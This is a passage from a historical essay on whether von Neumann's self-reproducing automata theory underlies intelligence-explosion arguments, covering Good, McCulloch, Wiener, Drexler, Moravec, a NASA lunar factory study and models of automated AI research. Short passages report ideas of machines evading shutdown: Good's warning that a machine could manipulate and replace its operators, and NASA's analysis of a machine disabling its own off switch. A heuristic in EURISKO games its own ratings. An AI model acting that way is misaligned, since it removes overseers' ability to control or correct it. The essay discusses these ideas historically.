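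But neither trend settles much, because both depend on the choice of scale. A chess player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and one rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. A linear gain in rating is therefore an exponential gain in the odds of winning. Chalmers admits that if his own argument works on one scale of intelligence, there is almost certainly another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails, so he limits it to scales that match ordinary intuitions. Von Neumann's "efficiency" raises the same problem because he left the term undefined.

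Chalmers makes two other replies to the worry that progress will run down. One is that designers can avoid getting stuck at a design that no small change can improve. They can do this by "hill-leaping", or seeing a promising design some distance away and going straight to it. Random changes to von Neumann's tape could make such a leap only by chance. This is a good answer to the worry about getting stuck, but it does not show that the leaps will keep getting larger.

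He also replies that speed and numbers might be enough even if intelligence levels off. A being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project would be far beyond any human. This argument makes a very powerful system plausible, but not one that keeps improving.

### Whether more machines can make up for harder ideas

The strongest reply to Thorstad relies on copying AI researchers. Diminishing returns mean that a fixed amount of research produces less and less progress, but progress can still speed up if better AI also increases the amount of research. In Thorstad's own example of computer chips, research became eighteen times less productive, but the doublings continued because the industry spent vastly more on research. Thorstad answers that such spending cannot keep rising, which is a fair point about human researchers. But the supply of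 AI researchers might grow by itself, because better software lets the same computers do more research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

Economists who study the question reduce it to a number, r. Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of computers. Then r is the number of times the automated workforce doubles as a result of each doubling of the total research done so far. This definition of r does not depend on any scale of intelligence. If one doubling of research takes a year, then in a simple model the next takes about 0.87 years when r is 1.2, exactly a year when r is 1, and about 1.15 years when r is 0.8. Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they push r below 1.

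Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They stress that the data are limited. Thorstad's complaint about the Turing example also applies here, because these estimates come from one period and an explosion would require r to stay above 1 well beyond it.

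Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, the computers available to one leading company could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Copying improves nothing by itself, but it could supply the labour for improvement. This point doesn't depend on von Neumann's theory, since people copy programs all the time. His machines build their own bodies from an unlimited supply of parts, while copies of a program have to share the computers that exist.

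Copying a machine speeds up research only if the machine can do research. Even then, the copies may duplicate each other's work. If the speed of progress rises with the square root of the number of researchers, 1,024 copies make progress only 32 times as fast as one copy would.

Having more researchers may also not make up for less talented ones. Tadepalli points out that under the standard economic model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and distinguishes progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from progress in efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing produces on those tasks.

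In this model, an explosion needs progress in both efficiency and capability. Efficiency gains alone are not enough, because the tasks AI still cannot do limit the overall speedup. As Thorstad points out, if the steps that take up nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can be sped up without limit but the rest cannot be sped up at all, the whole algorithm becomes at most ten times as fast. Capability progress raises that limit by leaving fewer tasks that AI cannot do. But capability progress alone is not enough either, because it spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

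Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both of which must exceed 1. The 95% intervals are wide, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, and 49% of the simulations produce an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

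The model behind the 49% leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, so the figure is not a full forecast. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

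## Did the first arguments for an intelligence explosion rest on the theory?

Good first argued for an intelligence explosion in 1959 and gave it that name in a 1965 paper. His argument doesn't use self-reproducing machines, and neither paper credits von Neumann with any part of it. Of the writers who discussed reproducing machines in those years, Warren McCulloch, who had attended von Neumann's 1948 lecture, came closest to Good's idea.

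### McCulloch's addition

In September 1952, McCulloch read *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots*, a paper on how machines might acquire rules of conduct, to a conference on science, philosophy and religion in New York. He imagined chess-playing machines that start with only a desire to play and a desire to win. Nobody tells them the rules, but their opponents stop playing whenever a machine makes an illegal move, and the machine works out the rules from that. It may conclude that nobody can move two pieces at once, which turns out to be wrong the first time an opponent castles. McCulloch called these machines ethical because they learn how to behave from the others they play with, unlike machines that have the rules programmed or wired in.

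Near the end he turned to von Neumann. He repeated the workshop rule, that a machine normally makes machines simpler than itself, and said this limitation disappears when the maker is complex enough. He described the self-reproducing design as a general-purpose Turing machine joined to an assembling machine and a tape duplicator. He added that such a machine, being "inherently capable of learning", could make other machines that are better adapted to its environment, or that change as the environment changes.

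McCulloch added the learning himself. Von Neumann's machine follows and copies its tape, and the changes he discussed in 1948 were random. Muehlenbein, in *Artificial Intelligence and Neural Networks*, writes that von Neumann doubted whether learning from a teacher would lead to artificial intelligence, and worked on complication and self-reproduction instead. McCulloch took the learning from his own earlier discussion of Turing. A Turing machine reads and writes marks on a tape, and McCulloch argued that if the outside world can also write on that tape, the machine can draw conclusions from experience.

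This shows that a general-purpose machine could run a learning program, but someone still has to supply the program. It is also unclear how the offspring would benefit from what the parent learns. Suppose a reproducing machine carries a chess player as its extra device D, and after a hundred games the player has learned to value its bishops more highly. The new values are in the parent's working body, but the parent builds its offspring from the description tape, which still has the old values, so the offspring plays no better than its parent did at first. The offspring inherits the new values only if the parent also rewrites the tape. In the manuscript he began in late 1952, von Neumann suggested devices that could do this, but McCulloch did not mention the problem.

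Even with that gap filled, McCulloch's sentence supports only claim (4), that successors do better at some task. McCulloch does not say that they become better at designing successors, or that the gains continue. Adaptation can also end, because a machine perfectly adapted to an unchanging environment has nothing left to gain.

McCulloch presented *Toward Some Circuitry of Ethical Robots* in 1952, and the journal Acta Biotheoretica printed it in 1956. He wanted to explain the past, not forecast the future. Two colleagues, David Wheeler and Henry Quastler, had told him that specifying a self-reproducing machine takes about as much information as a full-sized protein molecule can carry, and he believed this was the smallest molecule known to reproduce. He therefore suggested that people might be the latest in a line of robots, each descended from simpler ones, "back to the primordial slime".

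### Shannon, Wiener and Minsky

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote a memorial article in 1958, *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, which cites both von Neumann's 1948 lecture and his unfinished manuscript. Shannon describes the question of whether machines can build identical machines, and the more ambitious question of whether successive generations can build increasingly complex ones.

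Shannon also reported von Neumann's critical size, at or above which some automata can reproduce or even evolve, "given a suitable definition of efficiency". He was firmer than von Neumann, presenting as something von Neumann had pointed out a claim that von Neumann had qualified with "probably". But Shannon kept the condition about efficiency and made no forecast about machine intelligence. He expected exploring the areas von Neumann had opened to take many years.

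The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things. His book *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) discusses machines that learn and machines that reproduce, but it mentions von Neumann only in connection with game theory. Wiener describes his own method of machine reproduction and refers readers to the 1961 edition of his book *Cybernetics* for the mathematics.

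Wiener treats a machine as a device that turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. To copy an unknown machine, he uses a set of standard machines whose outputs, added in the right proportions, can approximate the output of any stable machine. He feeds the same random electrical noise into the unknown machine and a standard one, multiplies their outputs, and averages the product over time. He chooses the standard machines so that this average is 1 for a standard machine paired with itself and 0 for two different standard machines.

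Suppose the unknown machine behaves like three parts of standard machine P plus two parts of standard machine Q. Comparing it with P gives an average of 3 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 3, and with Q, 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2. Setting the dials of a second apparatus to these two numbers makes it behave like the unknown machine.

Von Neumann had avoided copying by inspection, partly because sending signals into a working machine may change it. Wiener's method sends signals in, but it copies only what the machine does, not how its parts fit together. It also needs an apparatus that can already take on any pattern of behaviour, which the original does not build. Wiener noted that copying errors could be inherited, because each copy can serve as the next original, and that this leaves room for natural selection.

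Wiener's example of a learning machine was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM. It scored each possible move with a weighted sum of factors such as mobility and the number of pieces, and it adjusted the weights based on past games. Wiener reported that after about a day of practice it beat Samuel fairly consistently, until Samuel improved enough to beat it again. In Wiener's account, the program changes its weights but not its method of changing them, so it gets better at checkers but not at learning.

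Wiener called natural selection a kind of learning by the race, but he did not imagine machines that design ever better machines. He thought computers of his day were "very nearly incapable of programming themselves" when they had to work with vague ideas. He worried that a machine would pursue exactly the goal it had been given, at any cost. He compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son.

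The AI researcher Marvin Minsky came closer to Good's idea in *Artificial Intelligence*, a 1966 article for Scientific American. He expected a rapid evolutionary process to begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement. Like von Neumann, he wrote of a threshold, but he meant the point at which programs can improve themselves and their models of themselves. His forecast does not depend on self-reproduction, since a program can change itself without making a copy.

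### Good's argument in 1959

Good was a British mathematician and statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In December 1958 he gave a lecture at an IBM laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York, and IBM issued it as a report the following June. Most of the report is about the brain and the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's machine for learning to recognise patterns. The idea of an intelligence explosion appears on the last page of the text.

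In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) supposed that people had designed a machine that was "good enough", perhaps for $100 million. They could then have it design an even better machine, and "at this point an 'explosion' will clearly occur". He expected that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought the result could be a utopia or human extinction, depending on what the machines did, so he considered it important to give them the aim of serving people.

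Good's argument is only a few sentences long. It assumes that a sufficiently capable machine can design a better one, and asserts without further support that an intelligence explosion would follow. Good did not say how much better each machine would be than the last, or why the improvements would continue.

He guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or about 13 to 30 years. This assumed that it would happen within a century, which he thought more likely than not. One of his reasons was that evolution is "extremely wasteful and blind", whereas people can control artificial selection intelligently. He cited evolution as a reason to think that people could build a brain faster than nature did, and did not suggest that the machines would reproduce and evolve.

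The same report contains an idea closer to recursive self-improvement than anything in von Neumann's lectures. Good says that an organisation learns if it has an aim and uses experience to change its procedure in ways that tend to improve it. He calls the method of making these changes a procedure of type II. Improving that method is learning of type II, "and so on".

In Samuel's program, for example, the procedure is the way it chooses moves, and the type II procedure is the way it adjusts the weights. If the program also found a better way to adjust the weights, that would be learning of type II. A machine that did this would be getting better at improving itself, as claim (5) requires of successors. But Good used the idea only for a conjecture about the layers of the brain's cortex, and did not connect it with the intelligence explosion.

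### The argument of 1965, step by step

Good developed the argument in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, finished a first draft of the resulting paper in April 1963, and amended it slightly in May 1964. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), reasons as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
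2. The design of machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

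The first step defines an ultraintelligent machine but leaves open whether one can exist. Good thought it fairly probable that if people could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no calculation to support the factor of two.

The second step is hard to dispute. The third is plausible, because people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and a far better designer should be able to improve on their work. However, Good defines the machine by comparing it with any one person, while a large team would probably have designed it over many years. He considered spending a hundred billion dollars to simulate the neurons of a whole brain. A machine that designs better than any individual might not design better than the whole project that produced it.

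The gap between the third step and the fourth is more serious. The first machine is by definition a better designer than people, but it doesn't follow that the second machine can improve on itself by as much, or that the third can. If each gain were half the one before, the first three steps would still hold, but there would be no explosion. Good gives no argument at this point, saying only that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. Chalmers later tried to supply the missing premise with his proportionality thesis.

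None of the steps requires a machine to reproduce. An ultraintelligent machine could design its successor and leave human engineers to build it. Good also mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He replied that the machine could instead "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment", in which case no second machine is ever built.

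Good's argument and von Neumann's design therefore do not depend on each other. A proof that no machine can reproduce itself would not refute Good's argument, and von Neumann's design would still work if the gains from machine design quickly ran out.

Good's discussion of the intelligence explosion mentions only human reproduction. In August 1962, B. V. Bowden said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it is easier to construct human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought Bowden's remark showed that even highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion.

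### What Good cited

For the explosion itself, Good cited three of his own earlier pieces: a 1951 review of a book by the physicist D. R. Hartree, the 1959 report, and an essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence in the 1962 collection *The Scientist Speculates*. Of the more than one hundred works in the paper's reference list, twenty-nine are by Good and none is by von Neumann. The text never names von Neumann or discusses self-reproducing machines. Good writes a lot about "regeneration", but he means reconstructing a signal from a noisy version of it.

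The 1959 report cites von Neumann once, for a chapter in the 1956 book *Automata Studies*. The chapter is about building reliable machines from unreliable parts. Good mentions it while comparing theories of the brain in which a single neuron matters a great deal with theories in which it hardly matters.

In von Neumann's better method, as Shannon explains it, a bundle of wires replaces each single wire, and the signal depends on whether nearly all or very few of them are carrying a pulse. If a basic component fails once in 200 operations, using 60,000 times as many components reduces the chance of error to one in 10²⁰. A machine as complex and fast as the brain could then run for a hundred years with about one error. This work is about keeping a machine running and has no bearing on whether it can build a better one. In 1965 Good cited D. M. MacKay's chapter of *Automata Studies* but not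 von Neumann's.

Good returned to ultraintelligent machines in 1970 and 1982. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI risk posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes both papers. In 1970 Good warned that people might not be able to control a machine by switching off its power, since it could influence the choice of its operators and later replace them with robots. In 1982 he suggested that people might build an ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the problems of philosophy. The quoted passages mention neither von Neumann nor self-reproduction.

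People sometimes forget where they found an idea, so missing citations cannot prove a lack of influence. But Good was generous with credit. In the 1965 paper he even acknowledged a private remark from 1946 by the mathematician M. H. A. Newman, that a mathematician might use a computer as "rough paper". He also found it "curious" that people outside science fiction so seldom made the point about an intelligence explosion. He would hardly have written this if he had thought that von Neumann had already made the point in a well-known lecture.

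### Shared words and possible contact

Von Neumann and Good did use similar words. In 1949 von Neumann spoke of a "critical size" above which the building of automata can become "explosive". On the last page of his 1959 report, Good wrote of an "explosion" and a "critical size". The dates show which texts could have been Good's source.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1948 | Von Neumann gives the Hixon lecture |
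| December 1949 | He makes the "explosive" remark in Illinois |
| 1951 | The Hixon lecture appears in print. Good publishes the earliest piece he later cites for the explosion |
| September 1952 | McCulloch reads his paper in New York |
| 1958 | Shannon's memorial article appears |
| December 1958 | Good lectures at IBM |
| May 1964 | Good finishes the last draft of his second paper |
| 1966 | The Illinois lectures appear in print |

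Good could not have read the "explosive" remark in a published book before writing either of his papers, because it appeared in print two years after his last draft. He could have read the Hixon lecture, which contains the threshold but calls it a "minimum level". He could also have found the phrase "critical size" in Shannon's article, published the same year as his IBM lecture. But by citing his 1951 review, Good dated his own idea to the year the Hixon lecture was first published, well before Shannon's article.

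Good might also have heard about the theory in conversation. McCulloch gave his paper again in Birmingham, England, in 1953. Good also knew Wiener, and reported something Wiener had told him about the origins of a famous paper by McCulloch and Walter Pitts. He could have learned of the threshold through these contacts, but they are not evidence that he built his argument on it.

The two men also meant different things by a critical size. Von Neumann meant the size at which a machine can build its equal, while Good meant the size at which an artificial brain first becomes really useful. Good expected little from machines below that size, so he thought the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones would be very short. He therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance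 to adapt.

Their numbers also differ. Von Neumann guessed that his threshold was in the millions of parts. In 1965, Good suggested that a well-designed machine might be capable of learning to be ultraintelligent with 10⁹ components, while a carelessly designed one might need 10¹³. A machine of ten million parts could therefore be above von Neumann's threshold but have only a hundredth of the components in Good's lower figure. Good also remarked that designers can trade "money and complication" for ingenuity. He was treating complication as a drawback, whereas von Neumann had used the word for a machine's ability to do things.

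Nuclear physics is a likely common source for the vocabulary. A chain reaction dies out in a mass of uranium below the critical size and grows in a larger one. In his 1950 article *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing compared most minds to an atomic pile below the critical size, in which an idea from outside soon dies away, and asked whether a machine could be made supercritical. In 1965, Good called the brain's cortex a "cerebral atomic reactor" that needs something to keep its activity under control. "Explosion" was also a common word for rapid growth at the time, and Wiener wrote in 1964 of the "population explosion".

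Turing may be a likelier influence on Good than von Neumann, because he had worked with Good and discussed intelligence directly. Lukeprog quotes a 1951 talk in which Turing said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. But Good does not cite Turing in either paper, so there is no documentary evidence of Turing's influence either.

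The idea that machines might evolve beyond people is also much older than von Neumann's theory. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) describes several extended discussions of machines that reproduce and evolve, all written within a decade of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). One was by the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that machines would one day rule the world. Even if Good had written about evolving machines, he would not have needed von Neumann for the idea. Lukeprog's timeline calls von Neumann's remarks a "precursor idea" to the intelligence explosion, which is fair if it means only that von Neumann said something similar earlier.

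## What did Drexler and Moravec take from the theory?

Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised the idea of nanotechnology, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist, both predicted machines that reproduce and machines that design better machines. Drexler cited von Neumann only for the prediction about reproduction. Moravec did not cite the theory in his essays of 1978 and 1991. Both men had other grounds for expecting machine intelligence to grow.

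By then, engineers had begun to treat self-reproduction as a method of manufacturing. Freitas and Merkle point out that the extra device D in von Neumann's design can be a new feature that the offspring inherit, or a useful product that the machine makes while it copies itself. The engineers were interested in making products. According to Taylor and Dorin, people who work on replicators for manufacturing usually see evolution as a danger that the design should prevent, because the designers could lose control of machines that develop unexpected abilities.

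According to Freitas and Merkle, Freeman Dyson argued in lectures in 1970 and 1972 that self-reproducing machines belonged in the parts of the solar system that are hostile to people, since machines made of iron, aluminium and silicon need no water.

### A factory that copies itself on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a team at a NASA workshop in Santa Clara, California, designed a factory that would land on the Moon as a 100-ton "seed" and build copies of itself from lunar soil. The design appears in the workshop's proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (eds. Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). Freitas (1981), who took part, wrote that the theory of self-reproducing automata and existing automation technology made such a factory feasible.

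The seed would carry its own robots. Five would melt lunar soil with focused sunlight to lay a basalt floor, while others mined the surrounding ground. Chemical plants would extract the elements, a fabrication section would cast and cut parts, and an assembly section would join them, all under a roof of solar cells. After one working year the factory would be 120 metres across. It could then make 100 tons of its own components each working year, enough for one copy of itself.

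The team chose both figures as working assumptions. A hundred tons was very roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried to the Moon, and it lay between earlier estimates for similar systems. The team's estimates for the subsystems total 63 to 146 tons, so a 100-ton seed looked possible, though the team called its numbers crude.

Von Neumann gave his machine an unlimited stock of finished parts, but a lunar factory has to make its own. The team called this the problem of closure. The machines that make the parts have parts too, which the factory must also make. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, the machines that make them add 500 more kinds, the machines that make those add 250, and so on. The total approaches 2,000, so the factory can be finite. But if each kind of part requires at least one new kind, the list never ends.

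Materials raise a similar problem. With the mix of 84 elements that American industry used, the machines would have to process 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of factory. The team's own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. Making the last few per cent of the factory on the Moon would take most of the effort, so the team suggested that it might be cheaper to make 90 to 95% there and send the rest from Earth. These imports, which engineers called "vitamin parts", might include microelectronics and ball bearings.

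Once running, each factory would build a copy every working year, which the team's schedule spreads over two calendar years. One factory would become two, then four, and after ten working years there would be 512, making 51,200 tons a year in total. Growth would be faster if the factories worked together on one copy at a time. On that assumption, the team expected output to reach about 4 billion tons a year after 18 working years, roughly the output of all human industry. Each factory would still make only 100 tons a year, so the increase comes entirely from the number of factories. The calculation is about claim (1), that a machine can copy itself.

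### What the NASA team said about better machines

The team saw that von Neumann had not shown that machines would improve. In its history of the theory, the team asks whether there is any proof that a line of machines can become successively "better", such as more efficient or more capable, and answers that von Neumann left this problem "largely untouched". That is fair, since he never managed to formulate his question (E), about evolution, clearly.

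In the same history, the NASA team also used the word "explosive", but they meant growth in numbers, whereas von Neumann had meant growth in ability. They wrote that a universal constructor might build any number of sterile machines, but if it once builds a copy of itself that carries the instructions for further copies, the process can become "explosive". Such machines would then tend to drive out all others.

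In the team's plan, any improvements would come from people on Earth, who would redesign later factories by remote control as their needs changed. The factory would satisfy claim (4), that successors do better at a chosen task, because engineers would keep changing the description it follows.

The team also considered what would happen if people left the factories alone for a long time. The factories' programs would work like genes, and selection would favor programs that led to more copies, even if they made the factories worse at their job. Suppose an ordinary factory spends half its effort on goods for people and so needs two years to copy itself, while a changed one makes no goods and copies itself every year. Starting from one of each, after ten years there would be 32 ordinary factories and 1,024 changed ones.

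Selection might still favour more intelligent machines. The team described how factories could come to help their own kind and dismantle others. A machine that faked kinship would then get repairs and materials from strangers, and machines that could detect the fraud would have an advantage. The team noted that some biologists believed interactions like these had driven the growth of the human brain over a few million years. This is the study's best argument that reproduction could lead to intelligence, but it depends on a disputed account of human evolution, and the team presented it only as a possibility.

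The proposals for human control were simpler. The instructions could include a command to stop after a set number of copies, or a signal from Earth could cut a factory's main power. The team thought machines of about 100 to 10,000 kilograms would be harder to stop once there were many of them, and suggested building predator machines to take them apart.

The team also asked what a machine would need in order to find and disable its own off switch. They answered that it would need at least four abilities: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own hardware. They did not list reproduction, but they argued that a machine able to reproduce in an unpredictable environment would probably need some ability to reprogram itself, and that a machine able to repair itself could probably also rewire itself.

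This reasonably links reproduction to self-modification, although von Neumann's machine does not need to modify itself, because its environment is predictable and supplies everything it needs. A machine that can change itself may also change for the worse. The team did not think that reproduction made a machine more intelligent in principle. It observed that an ordinary computer, which cannot reproduce, can simulate machines that do, so building them would not extend what computers can already do in theory.

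### Drexler's molecular replicators

Drexler opened the chapter on replicators in *Engines of Creation* (1986) with a NASA scientist's prediction, made on CBS radio in March 1981, that engineers would build self-replicating robots within twenty years. Drexler agreed that such robots were possible but was more interested in much smaller ones. He proposed the assembler, a molecular machine with an arm about a hundred atoms long that builds objects by bonding atoms or small groups of atoms into place.

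Drexler cited von Neumann to show that machines can reproduce. According to him, scientists had generally accepted this since 1951, when von Neumann outlined the principles, and biologists later found that cells follow the same principles. This is a correct use of the theory, which supports claim (1). The theory shows that self-copying involves no contradiction, and bacteria strengthen the claim by independently showing that molecules can do it.

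Drexler's replicator is much like von Neumann's. A device reads a tape and moves an arm according to its instructions, while conveyors bring in molecules. Drexler wrote that the tape holds the instructions for building the arm, the reader, the other machinery and "the tape itself". Taken literally, this would bring back the endless regress that von Neumann avoided by having the machine copy the tape without interpreting it. But Drexler probably meant only that the instructions include a short command to copy the tape.

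The molecular version also avoids most of the closure problem. A lunar factory must make its own motors and computer chips, but a molecular replicator builds with atoms, which, as Drexler noted, "come ready-made" and are all alike. Like von Neumann's machine, it starts with a supply of ready-made parts, although it still needs suitable chemicals and energy.

Drexler was more careful about assemblers than some readers assumed. As Freitas and Merkle note, the phrase "universal assembler" occurs in *Engines of Creation* only as a section heading, and Drexler wrote that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist.

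### The doubling example

Drexler estimated that a replicator would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but assumed a billion to be safe. If it places a million atoms a second, it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. Ten hours is enough for 36 rounds of copying.

If only the first replicator builds, it makes 36 copies in that time. If every copy also builds, the number of replicators doubles each round and reaches 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion, after 36 rounds.

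They would still be hard to see. If the atoms are mostly carbon, one replicator weighs about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms, so all 68.7 billion weigh little more than a milligram. Thirty more doublings, which take another eight hours and twenty minutes, bring their total weight to more than a ton. Drexler calculated that in less than two days the replicators would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of chemicals long before.

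A better design that copied itself in 500 seconds would allow 72 doublings in ten hours instead of 36. But doubling doesn't produce that design, so the example supports only claim (1).

Drexler expected replicators to improve through engineering design rather than evolution. He wrote that mutation and selection could no more turn a synapse into a mechanical computer than a breeder could turn a horse into a car.

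### Automated engineering in the same book

Drexler makes his case for self-improving technology in the next chapter, on thinking machines. His main example is EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat and others developed at Stanford. EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to choose what to try, to evaluate the results, and to create new heuristics or rate existing ones. It could therefore change the rules it used to find better rules, a process Good had called learning of type II.

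In 1981, Lenat used EURISKO to design a fleet for a national tournament of a war game that nobody connected with the program had ever played. The program tested designs against each other overnight, and in the morning Lenat discarded the poor ones and guided the program. The fleet won every round, and a different fleet won the next year under changed rules. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program about 40%.

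EURISKO is some evidence for claim (5), that successors also get better at designing successors, because its improved heuristics could help it find further improvements. It also shows how such a process can go wrong. One heuristic reached the highest possible rating by being credited with part of every valuable discovery. Lenat had to add other heuristics to remove such parasites, or the program would have improved its ratings more than its ideas. Drexler had already conceded in *Space and Advanced Technology* (1984) that EURISKO's ability to find new ways of representing knowledge was "sharply limited".

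Drexler also expected AI to become extremely fast. He estimated that a machine built like a brain could think at least a million times faster than a person, because electronic switches respond far faster than synapses. A block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, using 15 megawatts and a strong flow of cooling water, would do a year of an engineer's work in ten seconds. This estimate depends on the speed of electronics, not on whether the machine can reproduce.

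When critics said that people cannot build machines more intelligent than themselves, Drexler pointed to evolution, through which "speechless ancestors" had produced more intelligent descendants without thinking about it. Chalmers later made much the same argument. Drexler's answer did not use von Neumann's claim that a machine can build another more complicated than itself.

### How Drexler connected replicators and AI

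*Engines of Creation* does link the two cases. Drexler expected automated engineering and assemblers to speed up each other's development. Automated engineering would design molecular machines and so bring assemblers sooner. Assemblers would then build faster computers for the AI systems and the apparatus for their experiments. They would also let researchers study the brain in enough detail to imitate it without fully understanding it.

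Replicators matter to this argument because fast design does little good if construction remains slow. Suppose a new computer takes a year to design and another year to build. A designer that works a million times faster cuts the total from two years to about one. If replicating assemblers can also build the computer in a day, the total falls to about a day. This is the strongest part of Drexler's argument, because reproduction removes a delay that would otherwise limit how quickly one generation of machines follows another.

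But claim (6), that each round gains enough to sustain or speed up the next, still depends on how much better the new designs are. Drexler's main support for it is that progress had sped up before, first with language and then with science. He forecast a rapid but limited explosion. After a "great upward leap", he wrote, many fields would reach the limits set by natural law, and progress there would halt on a "lofty plateau".

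AI and assemblers do not depend on each other in principle. In the 1984 article, which does not mention von Neumann, Drexler wrote that the breakthrough in AI might come before or after assemblers. If it came first, machines would design better machines while people and ordinary factories built them.

### Drexler's later revisions

Drexler later gave up the free-standing replicator as the basis of molecular manufacturing. He was still describing one in a Stanford course in 1991, and Freitas and Merkle call that type of design the most faithful to von Neumann's original machine. But in 1992 he published a technical analysis of a factory. According to Freitas and Merkle, it would pass small organic molecules through ten stages, with larger machines joining larger components at each stage, and produce an object of around a kilogram in about an hour.

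In a 2004 paper, Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. A Medley of Potpourri's *K Eric Drexler* (2018) describes this as an attempt to clarify Drexler's earlier concerns about runaway replicators, a scenario that *Engines of Creation* had called "grey goo".

This change removes Drexler's main reason for citing von Neumann in *Engines of Creation*. A factory can make computers quickly and cheaply even if it can't build another factory by itself, so faster design and faster construction could still speed each other up. Drexler's argument for accelerating technology therefore doesn't depend on a self-reproducing machine.

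Drexler made a similar change to the usual picture of self-improving AI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he argued that automating research and development could improve AI without any single agent rewriting itself. In *About the Author*, he describes his current work as applying the methods he developed for molecular engineering to a world transformed by AI.

For example, one system might propose a new training method, a second might write the code and a third might test the result, while people decide what to use. If the new method produces better versions of all three, those versions can do the next round of research better. Claim (5) could then be true of the three systems together, although none of them has copied or modified itself.

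This version is further from von Neumann's than the one in *Engines of Creation* because no single machine in it builds its own successor. The question of claim (6) still applies, since good ideas can still become harder to find when many systems divide the work.

### Moravec's factories in the asteroids

Moravec, who reviewed Drexler's book in 1986, had written about self-reproducing machines in 1978, as a researcher at Stanford. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, he imagined "immensely lucrative self-reproducing robot factories in the asteroids". Solar-powered machines would mine raw materials, and robots would turn them into more robots and more factories. Von Neumann appears only at the beginning of the essay, where Moravec mentions him and Turing as scientists who had hoped that machines might soon think.

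Moravec observed that the factories would multiply exponentially if they reproduced faster than they wore out. For example, if 1,000 robots build 300 new ones a year and 100 wear out, the population grows by 20% a year and doubles in about four years. If they build only 50, the population shrinks. Moravec thought that selling a small share of the factories' output could make someone very rich.

He treated the growth of intelligence as a separate process. Once people were no longer necessary in space industry, he wrote, the machines' "physical growth rate" would climb. Once machines surpassed people in intelligence, their "intellectual growth rate" would rise similarly, because they would use their discoveries to make themselves "smarter still". He therefore did not infer claim (5) from claim (1).

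Moravec's essay connects reproduction to intelligence through the cost of labour. He expected robots to become cheap partly because other robots would assemble them, and "multitudes of cheap machines" to work as programmers and engineers on their own hardware and software. Each generation would then be cheaper and more intelligent than the last. Moravec thus gave reproduction a role in improving machines without claiming that reproduction itself produces intelligence. His argument resembles the recent one that copies of AI researchers could make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

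The argument works only if the machines can already do engineering. Moravec expected that they would, partly because intelligence had evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals, which suggested to him that it does not require improbable leaps. The cost of computing had also fallen tenfold every five years since the 1950s. He estimated that computers of the time were about a million times less powerful than a human brain, and concluded from a comparison with evolution that "truly smart machines" should exist by 2010.

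These reasons support the idea that machines could reach human intelligence, but they give less support to claims about what happens afterwards. Moravec wrote that there was no reason to think human ability was an upper limit. Even if he was right, the gains could shrink with each generation, which he doesn't consider in the essay. The falling prices he relied on also came from human work, so the trend could not show how much faster machines would improve their own designs.

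In the last part of the essay, which is about people who transfer their minds to computers, Moravec gave copying and improvement different purposes. A person who has become a program can make many copies as protection against death, and can also examine and change the program to become more capable.

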